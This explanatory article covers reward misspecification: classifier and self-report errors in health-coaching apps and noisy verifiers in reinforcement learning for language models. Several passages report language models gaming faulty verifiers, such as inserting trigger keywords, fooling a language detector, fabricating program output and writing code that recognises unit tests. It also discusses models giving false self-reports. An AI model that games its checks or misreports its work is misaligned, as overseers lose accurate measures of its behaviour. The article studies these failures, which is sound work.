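# Reward misspecification from self-reports and activity classifiers

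## The learner, the behaviour and the two ways of scoring it

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward an AI system learns from and the behaviour its designer wants more of. One of its many causes arises when nobody observes the behaviour directly, so the designer must compute the reward from some trace the behaviour leaves, and that trace may be wrong. For example, a fitness app cannot watch its users exercise, and a company that trains a language model cannot read every answer the model writes.

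The *learner* is the AI system whose choices training adjusts to raise its reward. The *target behaviour* is what the designer cares about, such as exercise actually done or instructions actually followed. Two common ways to score it are self-reports and activity classifiers. A *self-report* is a person's or model's statement about their own behaviour, such as a survey answer about exercise or a language model's account of how it finished a task. An *activity classifier* is a program that assigns a behaviour label from sensor data, logs or text, such as the software in a wristband that marks an hour as active.

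### How a learner uses reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner acts, receives a number, and repeats what scored well. In Murphy's (2024) survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that maps situations to actions or to probabilities of actions. A reward function then assigns a number, the *reward*, to the chosen action in that situation. The algorithm looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

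*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The policy observes the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is nearly random and the temperature swings widely. Over many rounds, switching the heater on in a cold room earns more reward than leaving it off, so the policy learns to do this without anyone writing the rule down. If the thermometer read five degrees too high, the same procedure would hold the room at 65°F and still collect full reward.

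In this invented example, a coaching app chooses between message A, which suggests a walk, and message B, which suggests cycling. In the next hour, 40% of users are truly active after A and 50% after B. The app should send B, which would mean about a hundred more active users for every thousand messages, but it never sees these rates and has to learn this from scores.

In Murphy's terms this is a *bandit* problem, in which each action has an unknown average reward and no action changes the circumstances of the next choice. Suppose first that the scoring is perfect, so the app receives 1 for each active user and 0 for each inactive one. It could then use Thompson sampling, which Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, call the most common approach in digital health trials of this kind. The app begins by treating every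 success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Once it has sent a message *n* times, with *s* active users, its estimate of that message's success rate is a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) distribution, whose mean is (1 + *s*)/(2 + *n*). Four active users in ten sends of A give a mean of 0.42, and five in ten sends of B give 0.50. Before each new send the app draws one random value from each distribution and sends the message with the higher draw. At this stage B would win about two draws in three, so A would keep getting trials in case its early results were bad luck.

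Even with perfect scores, A can look like the better message by chance. This would happen about 7% of the time after a hundred sends of each message, and almost never after a thousand. More data reduces this sampling error but does not correct a wrong score, because it only makes the estimate of the average score more precise, whatever that score measures.

### From behaviour to reward

A real app has only estimates of the true ones and zeros. The learner's action either prompts the target behaviour or doesn't. If the behaviour occurs, it leaves a trace in a sensor, a log or somebody's memory. A classifier, a fixed rule or the person's own answer turns that trace into a label or a count. A formula then converts the label or count into a reward, which the learner uses to update its policy.

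In HeartSteps V2, a trial of an activity app for people with raised blood pressure, an algorithm decides five times a day whether to send an activity suggestion, as Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) explain in *Personalized HeartSteps*. The decision depends on the user's situation, including their location, the temperature and recent step counts. The reward is the logarithm of the steps that the user's wristband records in the 30 minutes after the decision. This reward can be wrong for several reasons. The wristband counts some incidental hand movements as steps, a problem that Liao and colleagues acknowledge. If a user sets out for a walk 40 minutes after the suggestion, the reward doesn't include those steps. The program that computes the reward may also contain a bug.

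Error can also come from the designer's choice of what to measure. LowSalt4Life 2, the trial that Gonzalez and colleagues describe, uses an app to help people with hypertension eat less salt. Its algorithm decides whether to send a notification when a participant arrives at a grocery store or restaurant. The target behaviour is choosing low-sodium food, which no sensor detects. The team decided against asking participants in the moment because frequent questions were too great a burden, many answers would be missing, and self-reports might be a poor measure of real behaviour. They instead chose a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target behaviour. The proxy is whether the participant uses the app within 30 minutes of arriving.

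App use may be the wrong reward even when a phone logs it almost without error. Gonzalez and colleagues expect it to work as a proxy in the first months, when choosing low-salt food is not yet a habit. A participant who has formed the habit may buy low-salt food without opening the app, and the algorithm may respond by sending fewer messages than the team would like. The team accepted this, partly because notifications are a burden. They warn generally against conflating the algorithm's reward with the behaviour of interest. The warning also applies to HeartSteps, which uses steps counted at the wrist as a proxy for physical activity.

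*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) names three kinds of mismatch. In an *ontological* misspecification, the proxy and the true reward use different quantities to capture the same concept, as with app use and low-salt choices. In a *scope* misspecification, the proxy covers only a restricted domain, as a 30-minute window seems to. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. All three are design flaws, and a classifier's mistakes add to them.

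A toy case shows clearly how far a proxy can diverge from its target. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulated a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. A sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty, and the robot could either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that always used the rug scored 24.0 on the sensor and disposed of nothing. A policy that always used the bin scored 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 units of dirt on average. A small neural network then learned from the sensor's reward on one fixed layout, and ended with two cells covered and no dirt delivered to the bin. Osei built the gap between the sensor's score and actual cleaning into the environment on purpose, so the experiment cannot show how common such gaps are. It shows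 that the reward gives a learner no incentive to use the bin when both methods earn the same reward and the bin takes more steps.

The standard way to describe the gap is with two rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish the *true* reward, which reflects what the designer wants, from the *observed* reward, which the learner receives. A corruption function specifies which observed reward results from each true reward in each situation. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The function turns every true reward into the maximum in the shower, and may leave the reward unchanged elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning methods tolerate noise in the reward, but corruption is harder to handle because the observed reward may be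 wrong even on average.

A few rates describe the errors in yes-or-no labels. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) defines a false positive reward as a positive reward from the proxy where the original reward would have been negative. The *false positive rate* of a classifier is the share of cases without the target behaviour that it counts as having it. The *true positive rate* is the share of real instances that it recognises, and the *false negative rate* is the share that it misses, or one minus the true positive rate. For example, if a wristband recognises 80 of 100 hours of real exercise and marks 10 of 100 idle hours as active (again, invented numbers), its true positive rate is 0.8, its false negative rate is 0.2 and its false positive rate is 0.1.

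*Youden's J*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is 0.7 here. It is 1 for a classifier that makes no errors and 0 for one that marks exercise and idleness as active equally often. Computing any of these rates requires a *reference measure*, a more trustworthy and usually more expensive measurement against which to check the classifier or the report.

The rates may not show whether errors are random or systematic, which matters a great deal for learning. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the target behaviour occurred, as when the wristband misses one in five walks and one in five bicycle rides. It is *systematic* if its probability also depends on the learner's action, the situation or the form of the behaviour, as when the wristband misses a larger share of rides than of walks. The robot's shower is an extreme case of systematic error.

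### Scoring people and scoring a language model

In both health trials the learner acts on people and its reward depends on what they do, whereas a language model is rewarded for its own behaviour. In Lambert's description, a prompt takes the place of the situation, and the model's whole reply, called the completion, counts as a single action. A reward model or another classifier gives the completion one score. Each prompt is usually a separate round, so this is also a bandit problem, though with far more possible actions than two messages.

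| | Coaching app | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A message to the user | A completion |
| Target behaviour | The user exercises | The completion is correct or follows the instructions |
| Possible traces | Step counts, app logs, survey answers | The completion itself, logs of the model's actions, the model's own account |
| Source of the score | An activity classifier or the user | A verifier or the model |
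| What training changes | The choice of messages | The model's answers and, if they earn reward, its reports |

A *verifier* is a classifier that checks whether a model's output is correct or compliant, and its result is used as the model's reward. The simplest kind compares an answer *y* with a reference answer *y\** and gives a reward of 1 if they are equivalent and 0 if not. For code, unit tests can do the same job. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and says the policy cannot manipulate them directly.

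That overstates how reliable verifiers are. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), rule-based checkers in mathematics score many valid answers as wrong because their matching rules are brittle. Language models used as judges instead credit incorrect solutions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cites positional bias and sensitivity to prompt phrasing as reasons why the noise in model-based verifiers is neither uniform nor independent. At least part of the error is therefore systematic, in the sense used above.

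The two settings differ most in their self-reports. Users answer a survey for their own reasons, and the app's training can only change which messages the app sends. When a language model reports on its own work and the report affects its reward, the same training shapes both the work and the report, so a false report that increases reward can become more frequent, just as any other completion that increases reward can.

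One response is to reward the report separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. The model writes a separate report, called a *confession*, on whether its answer complied with instructions, and this report is rewarded only for honesty. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes four of the OpenAI researchers as saying that a model that misbehaved can be rewarded for admitting it and still keep any reward the misbehaviour earned in the main task.

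The same three problems can occur in both settings. *Classifier error* is a wrong label from a program, as when a wristband counts an hour of washing-up as a walk. *Strategic reporting* is choosing what to report based on its consequences, whether or not the report is true, as when a user claims a bicycle ride to stop the reminders. *Deliberate gaming* is choosing an action because it raises the score, knowing that it does not serve the target behaviour. For example, a user might shake the wristband while sitting on the sofa, or a model might write code that recognises the unit tests and returns the expected outputs.

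## What random classifier errors do to learning

Suppose the coaching app scores its two messages with a wristband classifier that has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Its errors are random, so both rates are the same after either message. Of every 1,000 users who receive message A, 400 exercise. The classifier detects 320 of them and wrongly counts 30 of the 600 who do not exercise, so the app records 350 active users. Of every 1,000 users who receive message B, 500 exercise, and the app records 400 + 25 = 425. B still scores higher, but the measured difference is 7.5 percentage points instead of the true 10.

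### The observed reward as a formula

Let *R* be the true reward, 1 if the user exercised and 0 if not, and let *r* be the reward the app receives. When *R* is 1, the average of *r* is the true positive rate. When *R* is 0, the average of *r* is the false positive rate. A single formula covers both cases:

average of *r* given *R* = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × *R* + false positive rate

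The difference in brackets is Youden's J. If a share *p* of users exercise after a message, the average of *R* for that message is *p*, which gives

expected observed reward = J × *p* + false positive rate

Here J is 0.75, so the average reward is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.35 for message A and 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.425 for message B. These are the same rates as in the head count.

The last step works only if both messages have the same two error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proves the same relationship for verifiers under two conditions. The error rates must not vary with the prompt or the answer, and, given whether an answer is correct, the error must be independent of how the model sampled it. Real verifiers can break the first condition.

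Subtracting A's expected reward from B's removes the false positive rate and leaves J × (*p*_B − *p*_A). As long as J is positive, the better message has the higher expected reward, though every gap between messages shrinks by the same factor. When J = 0, all messages earn the same on average, so a learner can't tell from the reward which one works. When J is negative, the order reverses. If the wristband recognised 50% of active users but counted 60% of idle users as active, A would earn 0.56 on average and B 0.55, and a learner with unlimited data would settle on A, the worse message.

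This threshold has little to do with ordinary accuracy. In an hour when 10% of users exercise, a classifier that labels everyone idle is right 90% of the time but has a J of 0.

The ranking is also safe only when the classifier's label is the whole reward. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.08 from the reward for message B because users find it more annoying. With true labels, B would still win by 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. With the wristband's labels, B loses by 0.005, because the errors shrink its advantage to 0.075 but don't change the penalty.

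### The price in extra data

A smaller gap takes more observations to distinguish from chance. For two yes-or-no rates, the number needed is proportional to the sum of their variances divided by the square of the gap, where a rate *q* has variance *q*(1 − *q*). This ratio is (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10² = 49 with perfect labels and (0.2275 + 0.2444) / 0.075² ≈ 84 with the wristband, about 1.7 times as much. A standard test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 385 sends of each message with perfect labels and about 660 with the wristband.

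After a hundred sends of each message, classifier errors raise the chance that A looks better from about 7% to about 12%. After a thousand sends of each, it is still well below one in a thousand. With more data, the app can therefore identify the better message, although its estimates converge on 35% and 42.5% rather than the true rates.

The number of extra observations the app needs depends on more than J. When the target behaviour is rare, false positives increase that number more than misses do. Suppose 4% of users exercise after A and 5% after B. Among a thousand users who receive A, the wristband recognises 32 active users and wrongly counts 48 idle ones as active, so most of the positive rewards are false. The app then needs about 3.2 times as many observations as it would with perfect labels. It would need only about 1.35 times as many if the wristband had the same J of 0.75 but missed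 a quarter of the exercise and made no false positives.

### Learning as competition between answers

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how random verifier errors affect GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training language models on verifiers' verdicts. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

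Subtracting the mean reward removes the false positive rate, as comparing two messages does. The average reward is the true positive rate for a right answer and the false positive rate for a wrong one, so their average advantages differ by J/σ, where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards.

In the model that Rad and colleagues built on this result, completions fall into a small number of types, each a recurring route to a right or a wrong answer. The types compete for a fixed total of probability. The mathematics comes from evolutionary biology, where a type spreads if it does better than the population's average. Let *w* be the probability that the model answers a prompt wrongly. With one right and one wrong type, it changes at the rate

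d*w*/d*t* = −η × (J/σ) × *w*²(1 − *w*)²

where η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive while the model gives both right and wrong answers, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. If J is positive, *w* falls towards 0 and the model learns. At J = 0 it has no tendency to move, although chance can still push it about. If J is negative, *w* rises towards 1.

The equation also implies that change is slow when *w* is close to 0 or 1. Change stops when *w* is exactly 1, because a model that never produces a right answer gives the verifier nothing to reward. If there are several types of right answer, the one that was most common at the start also crowds out the others.

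The question in the paper's title is whether noise only changes how fast learning happens or also where it ends up. According to the equation, training reaches the same endpoint for any positive J, but needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5 as at J = 1. The app is affected more, because halving J would roughly quadruple the data it needs. The equation follows the average change and leaves out random variation between individual samples, which the app must overcome.

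Verifier errors do move the endpoint if the designer adds a *KL penalty*, a common term that discourages the model from drifting from its original behaviour. Training then stops where reward and penalty balance. Errors weaken the reward's pull but not the penalty's, so the model stops closer to its original behaviour. The fixed cost of message B changed the app's choice in the same way.

### The coding experiments

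Rad and colleagues tested the predictions on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per prompt, and flipped each answer's unit-test result independently at set rates. They used no KL penalty, ran every setting five times for 1,410 training steps, and measured how many of 594 held-out problems the model solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

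| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

When J was 0, meaning the verifier was no better than a coin toss, the model stayed almost where it started. When J was slightly below 0, the model lost nearly all of its ability. Cut-off answers may explain some of that loss. Rad and colleagues point out that a failing model may write longer answers, and the training software gives a reward of 0 to any answer it cuts off. This would add false negatives and push J lower than the researchers intended.

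The evidence for "rate, not fate" is weaker. Every noisy run ended below the clean one. The model kept 73% of the clean gain at J = 0.7, and 40% or 23% at J = 0.3, depending on the type of error. Because training stopped after a fixed number of steps, either slower learning or a lower limit on final performance could explain this pattern. Rad and colleagues accept that 1,410 steps cannot show which is correct. The distinction may not matter much to a designer with a fixed training budget, since the finished model is worse either way.

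The two runs at J = 0.3 also show that false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for the late stage of learning, but under that formula a verifier with no false negatives should do better, and here it did worse. The early stage explains the result better. While the model solves about 13% of problems, the verifier that makes only false negatives rewards about 4% of answers, and the one that makes only false positives rewards about 74%. This gives σ values of 0.19 and 0.44, so J/σ is more than twice as large with false negatives only. Correct code was rare at this point, as exercise was in the 4% and 5% example.

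### How much noise training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported much greater tolerance of reward errors. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of the questions, from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the model scored about 5% before training. Its best score was 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, but training collapsed at 50%.

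If a share *f* of verdicts flips, both error rates equal *f* and J is 1 − 2*f*. The failure at 50% therefore occurs at J = 0, where learning should also stop in theory. The model lost surprisingly little before that point. At J = 0.2 it kept about 95% of the clean gain, whereas the coding model of Rad and colleagues kept at most 40% at J = 0.3.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests why. Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases common in careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". The model's score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then declined because its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. At that peak, a reward that ignored correctness had produced about 92% of the gain from clean rewards. With this model, MATH-500 scores can hardly be used to distinguish a good verifier from a useless one,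 so the small loss at 40% flips is weak evidence about tasks where the model has to learn which answers are right.

Lv and colleagues instead explain the result by arguing that the model learned to reason in its original training on text, that reinforcement learning mainly draws this ability out, and that even wrong answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding. They limit the claim to models with strong reasoning, since Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly. Errors also did more harm when the rewards came from trained reward models. On open-ended questions, a reward model with 75% accuracy did almost as well as one with 85%, but one with 65% accuracy produced a clearly worse language model. The weakest reward model's errors were probably not random, and its scores also varied less, so accuracy alone may not explain the drop.

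J therefore cannot predict by itself how much a given model will lose. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. They also describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Part of that loss may come from the training setup, which omitted the usual limit on how far one update can change the model. Restoring the limit raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

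The effect of flipped rewards also depends on whether the flips hit whole questions or single answers. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards of all answers to a question together, arguing that flipping single answers would only slow training and barely affect the final result. Evidence from GRPO suggests that single-answer flips do more harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compares the two on short Python problems. With 10% noise, the best validation score of Qwen3 8B was 0.891 when whole groups of answers flipped (six runs) and 0.864 when single answers did (two runs), against 0.900 without noise (four runs). With so few runs, the size of the difference is uncertain.

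The expected reward is the same whether errors flip whole groups or single answers, but GRPO treats the two cases differently because it divides by the standard deviation. If eight answers are all wrong and the whole group flips, all eight receive a reward of 1, so none has an advantage and the model does not change. If only one flips, it receives 1 and the others receive 0, which gives a wrong answer an advantage of about 2.6. Single flips favour no particular answer on average, but they add noise to training.

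Flipping whole groups did little harm at moderate rates. In the same experiments, performance fell by an average of at most 1 point with up to 20% noise and about 2 points at 30%, then dropped markedly from 40% onwards. But there were only 90 validation problems, so the confidence interval at 20% noise is wide, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that training is robust to noise. They varied the answer key, whereas Lv and colleagues flipped verdicts. The two papers are sometimes contrasted as though both had measured the same thing, despite this difference.

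The dataset they call contaminated comes from Shao and colleagues, who had reported that training on entirely incorrect answers came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. The answers were supposed to be a model's mistakes. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise the same answer in another format. Using GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the dataset. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys. It scored 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500 and 10.0 points below on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. These scores were about the same as when the reward checked only the format of the answer.

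None of this shows that Lv and colleagues' data were contaminated. Zhu and Kang object that random flips poorly represent verifier errors in practice, because rule-based verifiers are usually deterministic and return the same wrong verdict whenever the same answer appears. This objection limits where Lv and colleagues' result on flips applies, but it does not undermine the measurement.

A wrong answer key rewards one particular mistake and rejects everything else, including the right answer. Flipping the verdicts on a question instead rewards every wrong answer, so no single mistake gains on the others. In this dataset, the rewarded mistakes came from the same model that Zhu and Kang trained, so it was already inclined to make them. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones. The probability of a false positive depended on the answer's content,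 so the error was systematic.

For the same reason, the two papers' noise percentages are not comparable. Flipping 40% of verdicts gives a J of 0.2. If 40% of keys are wrong, the verifier still accepts right answers to the other 60% of questions, and it accepts a wrong answer only when that answer matches a wrong key. If one in five wrong answers to the questions with wrong keys does so (an invented figure), the false positive rate is 0.08 and J is 0.52. Judged by J alone, wrong keys should do much less harm than flips at the same percentage. Yet Zhu and Kang found losses that grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%, and they saw no safe level.

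Zhu and Kang also tested human errors, using BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. They drew 600 examples at random and found that 372 needed correction. Across five base models, training on the original 600 gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected versions.

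## What happens when classifier errors follow a pattern

In the coaching app, message A suggests a walk and message B suggests cycling. Suppose the wristband detects 90% of walks but only 60% of rides, and wrongly counts 5% of idle users as active after either message. Of every 1,000 users who receive A, 400 go for a walk. The wristband detects 360 of them and adds 30 of the 600 idle users, so the app records 390 active users, or 39%. Of every 1,000 who receive B, 500 go cycling. The wristband detects 300 of them and adds 25 of the 500 idle users, so the app records 325 active users, or 32.5%.

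The app therefore learns to send A, the worse message, and loses about a hundred active users for every thousand messages. Nobody misreported anything, and the learning algorithm works correctly. More data makes the wrong choice more likely. After a hundred sends of each message, A looks better about 80% of the time, and after a thousand, more than 99% of the time.

### Why the ranking reverses

Random errors shrink the gap between messages by a single factor, Youden's J. Here each message has its own J, 0.85 for A and 0.55 for B:

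A: 0.85 × 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.39

B: 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.325

Both values are far above 0, which would be enough to protect the ranking if errors were random, but is not enough when they follow a pattern. B keeps its lead only if the wristband recognises more than 73% of rides. If the true exercise rates after the two messages were closer, a milder pattern would reverse the ranking. For example, if 48% of users exercised after A, the wristband would have to recognise about 87% of rides to keep B ahead.

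A validation study that pooled all users would not reveal the problem. If the app sends both messages equally often, the wristband correctly detects 660 of every 900 active users and misclassifies 55 of every 1,100 idle users as active, which gives a fairly good J of 0.68.

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, distinguish reward errors that change the best policy from those that preserve it. The best policy stays the same, for instance, when the average observed reward rises in a straight line with the true reward. Random errors with a positive J produce one such line for all messages, whereas the wristband produces a different line for each message. The paper's method handles many errors that change the best policy, but it assumes that the error depends only on the true reward. The wristband violates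 this because a walker and a cyclist both have a true reward of 1 but different chances of receiving it.

Epidemiologists call misclassification *non-differential* if it is equally likely in the groups being compared and *differential* if it is not (EFSA, *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*). Non-differential errors usually make an effect look smaller, while differential errors can make it look smaller or larger. In simulations from *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, the median odds ratio came out 9% too high when testing detected 97.5% of cases among vaccinated people and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, so the vaccine looked less protective than it was. Swapping the two detection rates made the odds ratio 4% too low.

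### Patterns in real activity trackers

The 90% and 60% are invented, but gaps of this size exist. In *Automatic Identification of Physical Activity Type and Duration by Wearable Activity Trackers*, Dorn, Gorzelitz and colleagues (2019) tested three Fitbit models and one Garmin in a controlled setting. According to *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health*, the trackers correctly identified outdoor walking in 97% to 100% of 15-minute trials and cycling in 44% to 97%. If the false positive rate stayed at 5%, the app would still learn to send B with a tracker that identified cycling 97% of the time, but would switch to A with one that identified it 44% of the time.

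Cycling is hard to detect because it produces few impacts at the leg, trunk or wrist, and those impacts are not proportional to the energy used (Pesola, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2023, *Sensitivity and specificity of measuring children's free-living cycling*). In their study, a thigh-worn accelerometer detected cycling on 72.2% of the cycling trips that Finnish children recorded in travel logs. The logs were self-reported, so some apparent misses may be errors in the logs.

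How people do an activity can also affect how easy it is to detect. The classifier in *A “one-size-fits-most” walking recognition method for smartphones, smartwatches, and wearable accelerometers* recognised 92% to 97% of normal walking but at most 19% of treadmill walking at one mile per hour. An app that learned from this classifier's output would undervalue messages that get very slow walkers to walk.

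Devices differ in which activities they misclassify. In *Placement-Dependent Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Sensor Application Compared to an Accelerometer-Based System*, a tracker identified 96% to 98% of cycling but only 72% of running, and labelled most of the remaining running as walking. This error would matter if running earned more reward than walking, but not if all exercise counted equally. A designer therefore has to check the device's errors against the reward formula and the actions available to the learner.

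### Why the error rate changes during training

A false positive rate is an average over the cases the learner currently produces. When training changes those cases, the rate changes too, even if the classifier stays the same.

Suppose the designer adds a message C, which suggests tidying the kitchen as a break from sitting. Only 100 of every 1,000 recipients go for a walk, but the wristband misclassifies 40% of the others as active because of their arm movements. The app records 90 walkers and 360 non-walkers as active, for a total of 450, or 45%, which is higher than the rate for A or B. The overall false positive rate is about 5.6% while C makes up 1% of the messages and A and B share the rest equally, but it rises to 40% once the app sends only C.

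By contrast, the miss rate falls, because the learner moves away from behaviour that the classifier fails to recognise. When only A and B are available, in equal numbers, the wristband misses 27% of active users. After the app has settled on A, the wristband misses 10%, so the classifier appears to improve as the app makes the wrong choice.

Verifiers for language models may deteriorate in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that judged answers without a reference solution. As the model producing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%. That comparison did not involve reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that a similar shift occurs during training for verifiers with a reference answer.

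### An experiment with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied patterned errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect verifier. They needed a task whose answers a program can always check, so they chose sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, from Reasoning Gym, a library of generated exercises. They set the difficulty so that models got about 20% of answers right at the start and about 90% after training with the perfect verifier.

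In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, two small open models from different families, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model gave four answers to each of 64 new problems. The models learned only from the faulty verifier, whose average score is the *verifier reward*. To measure whether the models were getting better at arithmetic, the researchers also scored every answer with the perfect verifier and called this average the *oracle reward*.

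Some planted errors were random, with the verifier rejecting a fixed share of right answers or accepting a fixed share of wrong ones. Others were systematic and depended on the answer's format, its language, its distance from the right number or the presence of a keyword. After training, every model answered each of 500 new problems 16 times. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
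|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that lack this marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
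| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results by the shape of the oracle reward curve. Training is *delayed* if the curve lags behind that of clean training but ends at a similar level. It reaches a *plateau* if the curve rises and then flattens at a lower level, and it *collapses* if the curve eventually falls.

False negatives mostly caused delay, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false negative rate began close to 1, so J was close to 0 and the theory of random errors would predict almost no learning. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, which quickly lowered the false negative rate, and its arithmetic then improved. OLMo instead inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Neither strategy would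 work against a verifier that rejected every answer to a whole category of problems. In that case, the model could at best reach a plateau.

"Delay" may understate the harm in some of these runs. OLMo finished 13.5 points below clean training when the verifier rejected half of the model's correct answers at random, and 8.9 points below when it rejected answers without the formula marker. Training ran for a fixed number of steps, as in the coding experiments of Rad and colleagues, so we can't tell whether the model would have caught up.

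Training plateaued when the verifier accepted near-miss answers. If the right answer is 79.637 and the verifier accepts anything within 10%, a model can earn full reward with any number between about 71.7 and 87.6. By about step 50, the verifier accepted nearly all wrong answers. Almost every answer in a group then received the same reward, which left GRPO-style training with no advantages to learn from.

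When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it, both models ended with lower scores, even though the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers than before. The drop was larger for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range trains the model to overestimate or underestimate. For example, if the range runs from the right answer to 10% above it, a model whose sums are off by a few per cent is most likely to have its answers accepted if it aims about 5% too high.

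The two keywords had very different effects. Under the "Certainly" rule, the models put the word at the start of an answer and then mostly reasoned as usual, and their arithmetic stopped improving. Under the "python" rule, they wrote a short program and then made up its output because they couldn't run it. In one example, the model gave −33.054 for a sum that equals 79.637. Training rewarded this habit, and accuracy fell until almost no answers were right.

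### Conditional advantage

To explain the difference between the keywords, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a pattern, which measures whether answers containing the pattern tend to be better or worse than the model's other answers. They calculate each answer's advantage from the oracle's scores instead of the faulty verifier's, then average it over the answers that contain the pattern:

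C(*t*) = average of A\*(*y*) over all answers *y* that contain pattern *t*

Suppose two of four answers to a problem are right. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. A phrase has a conditional advantage of +1 if it appears only in the right answers, −1 if it appears only in the wrong ones, and 0 if it appears in one of each.

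The researchers then ran the keyword experiment on OLMo with many three-word phrases. They sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained model and found 149 suitable phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained a separate model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. Four of the phrases show the range of outcomes:

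| Phrase that earns full reward | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

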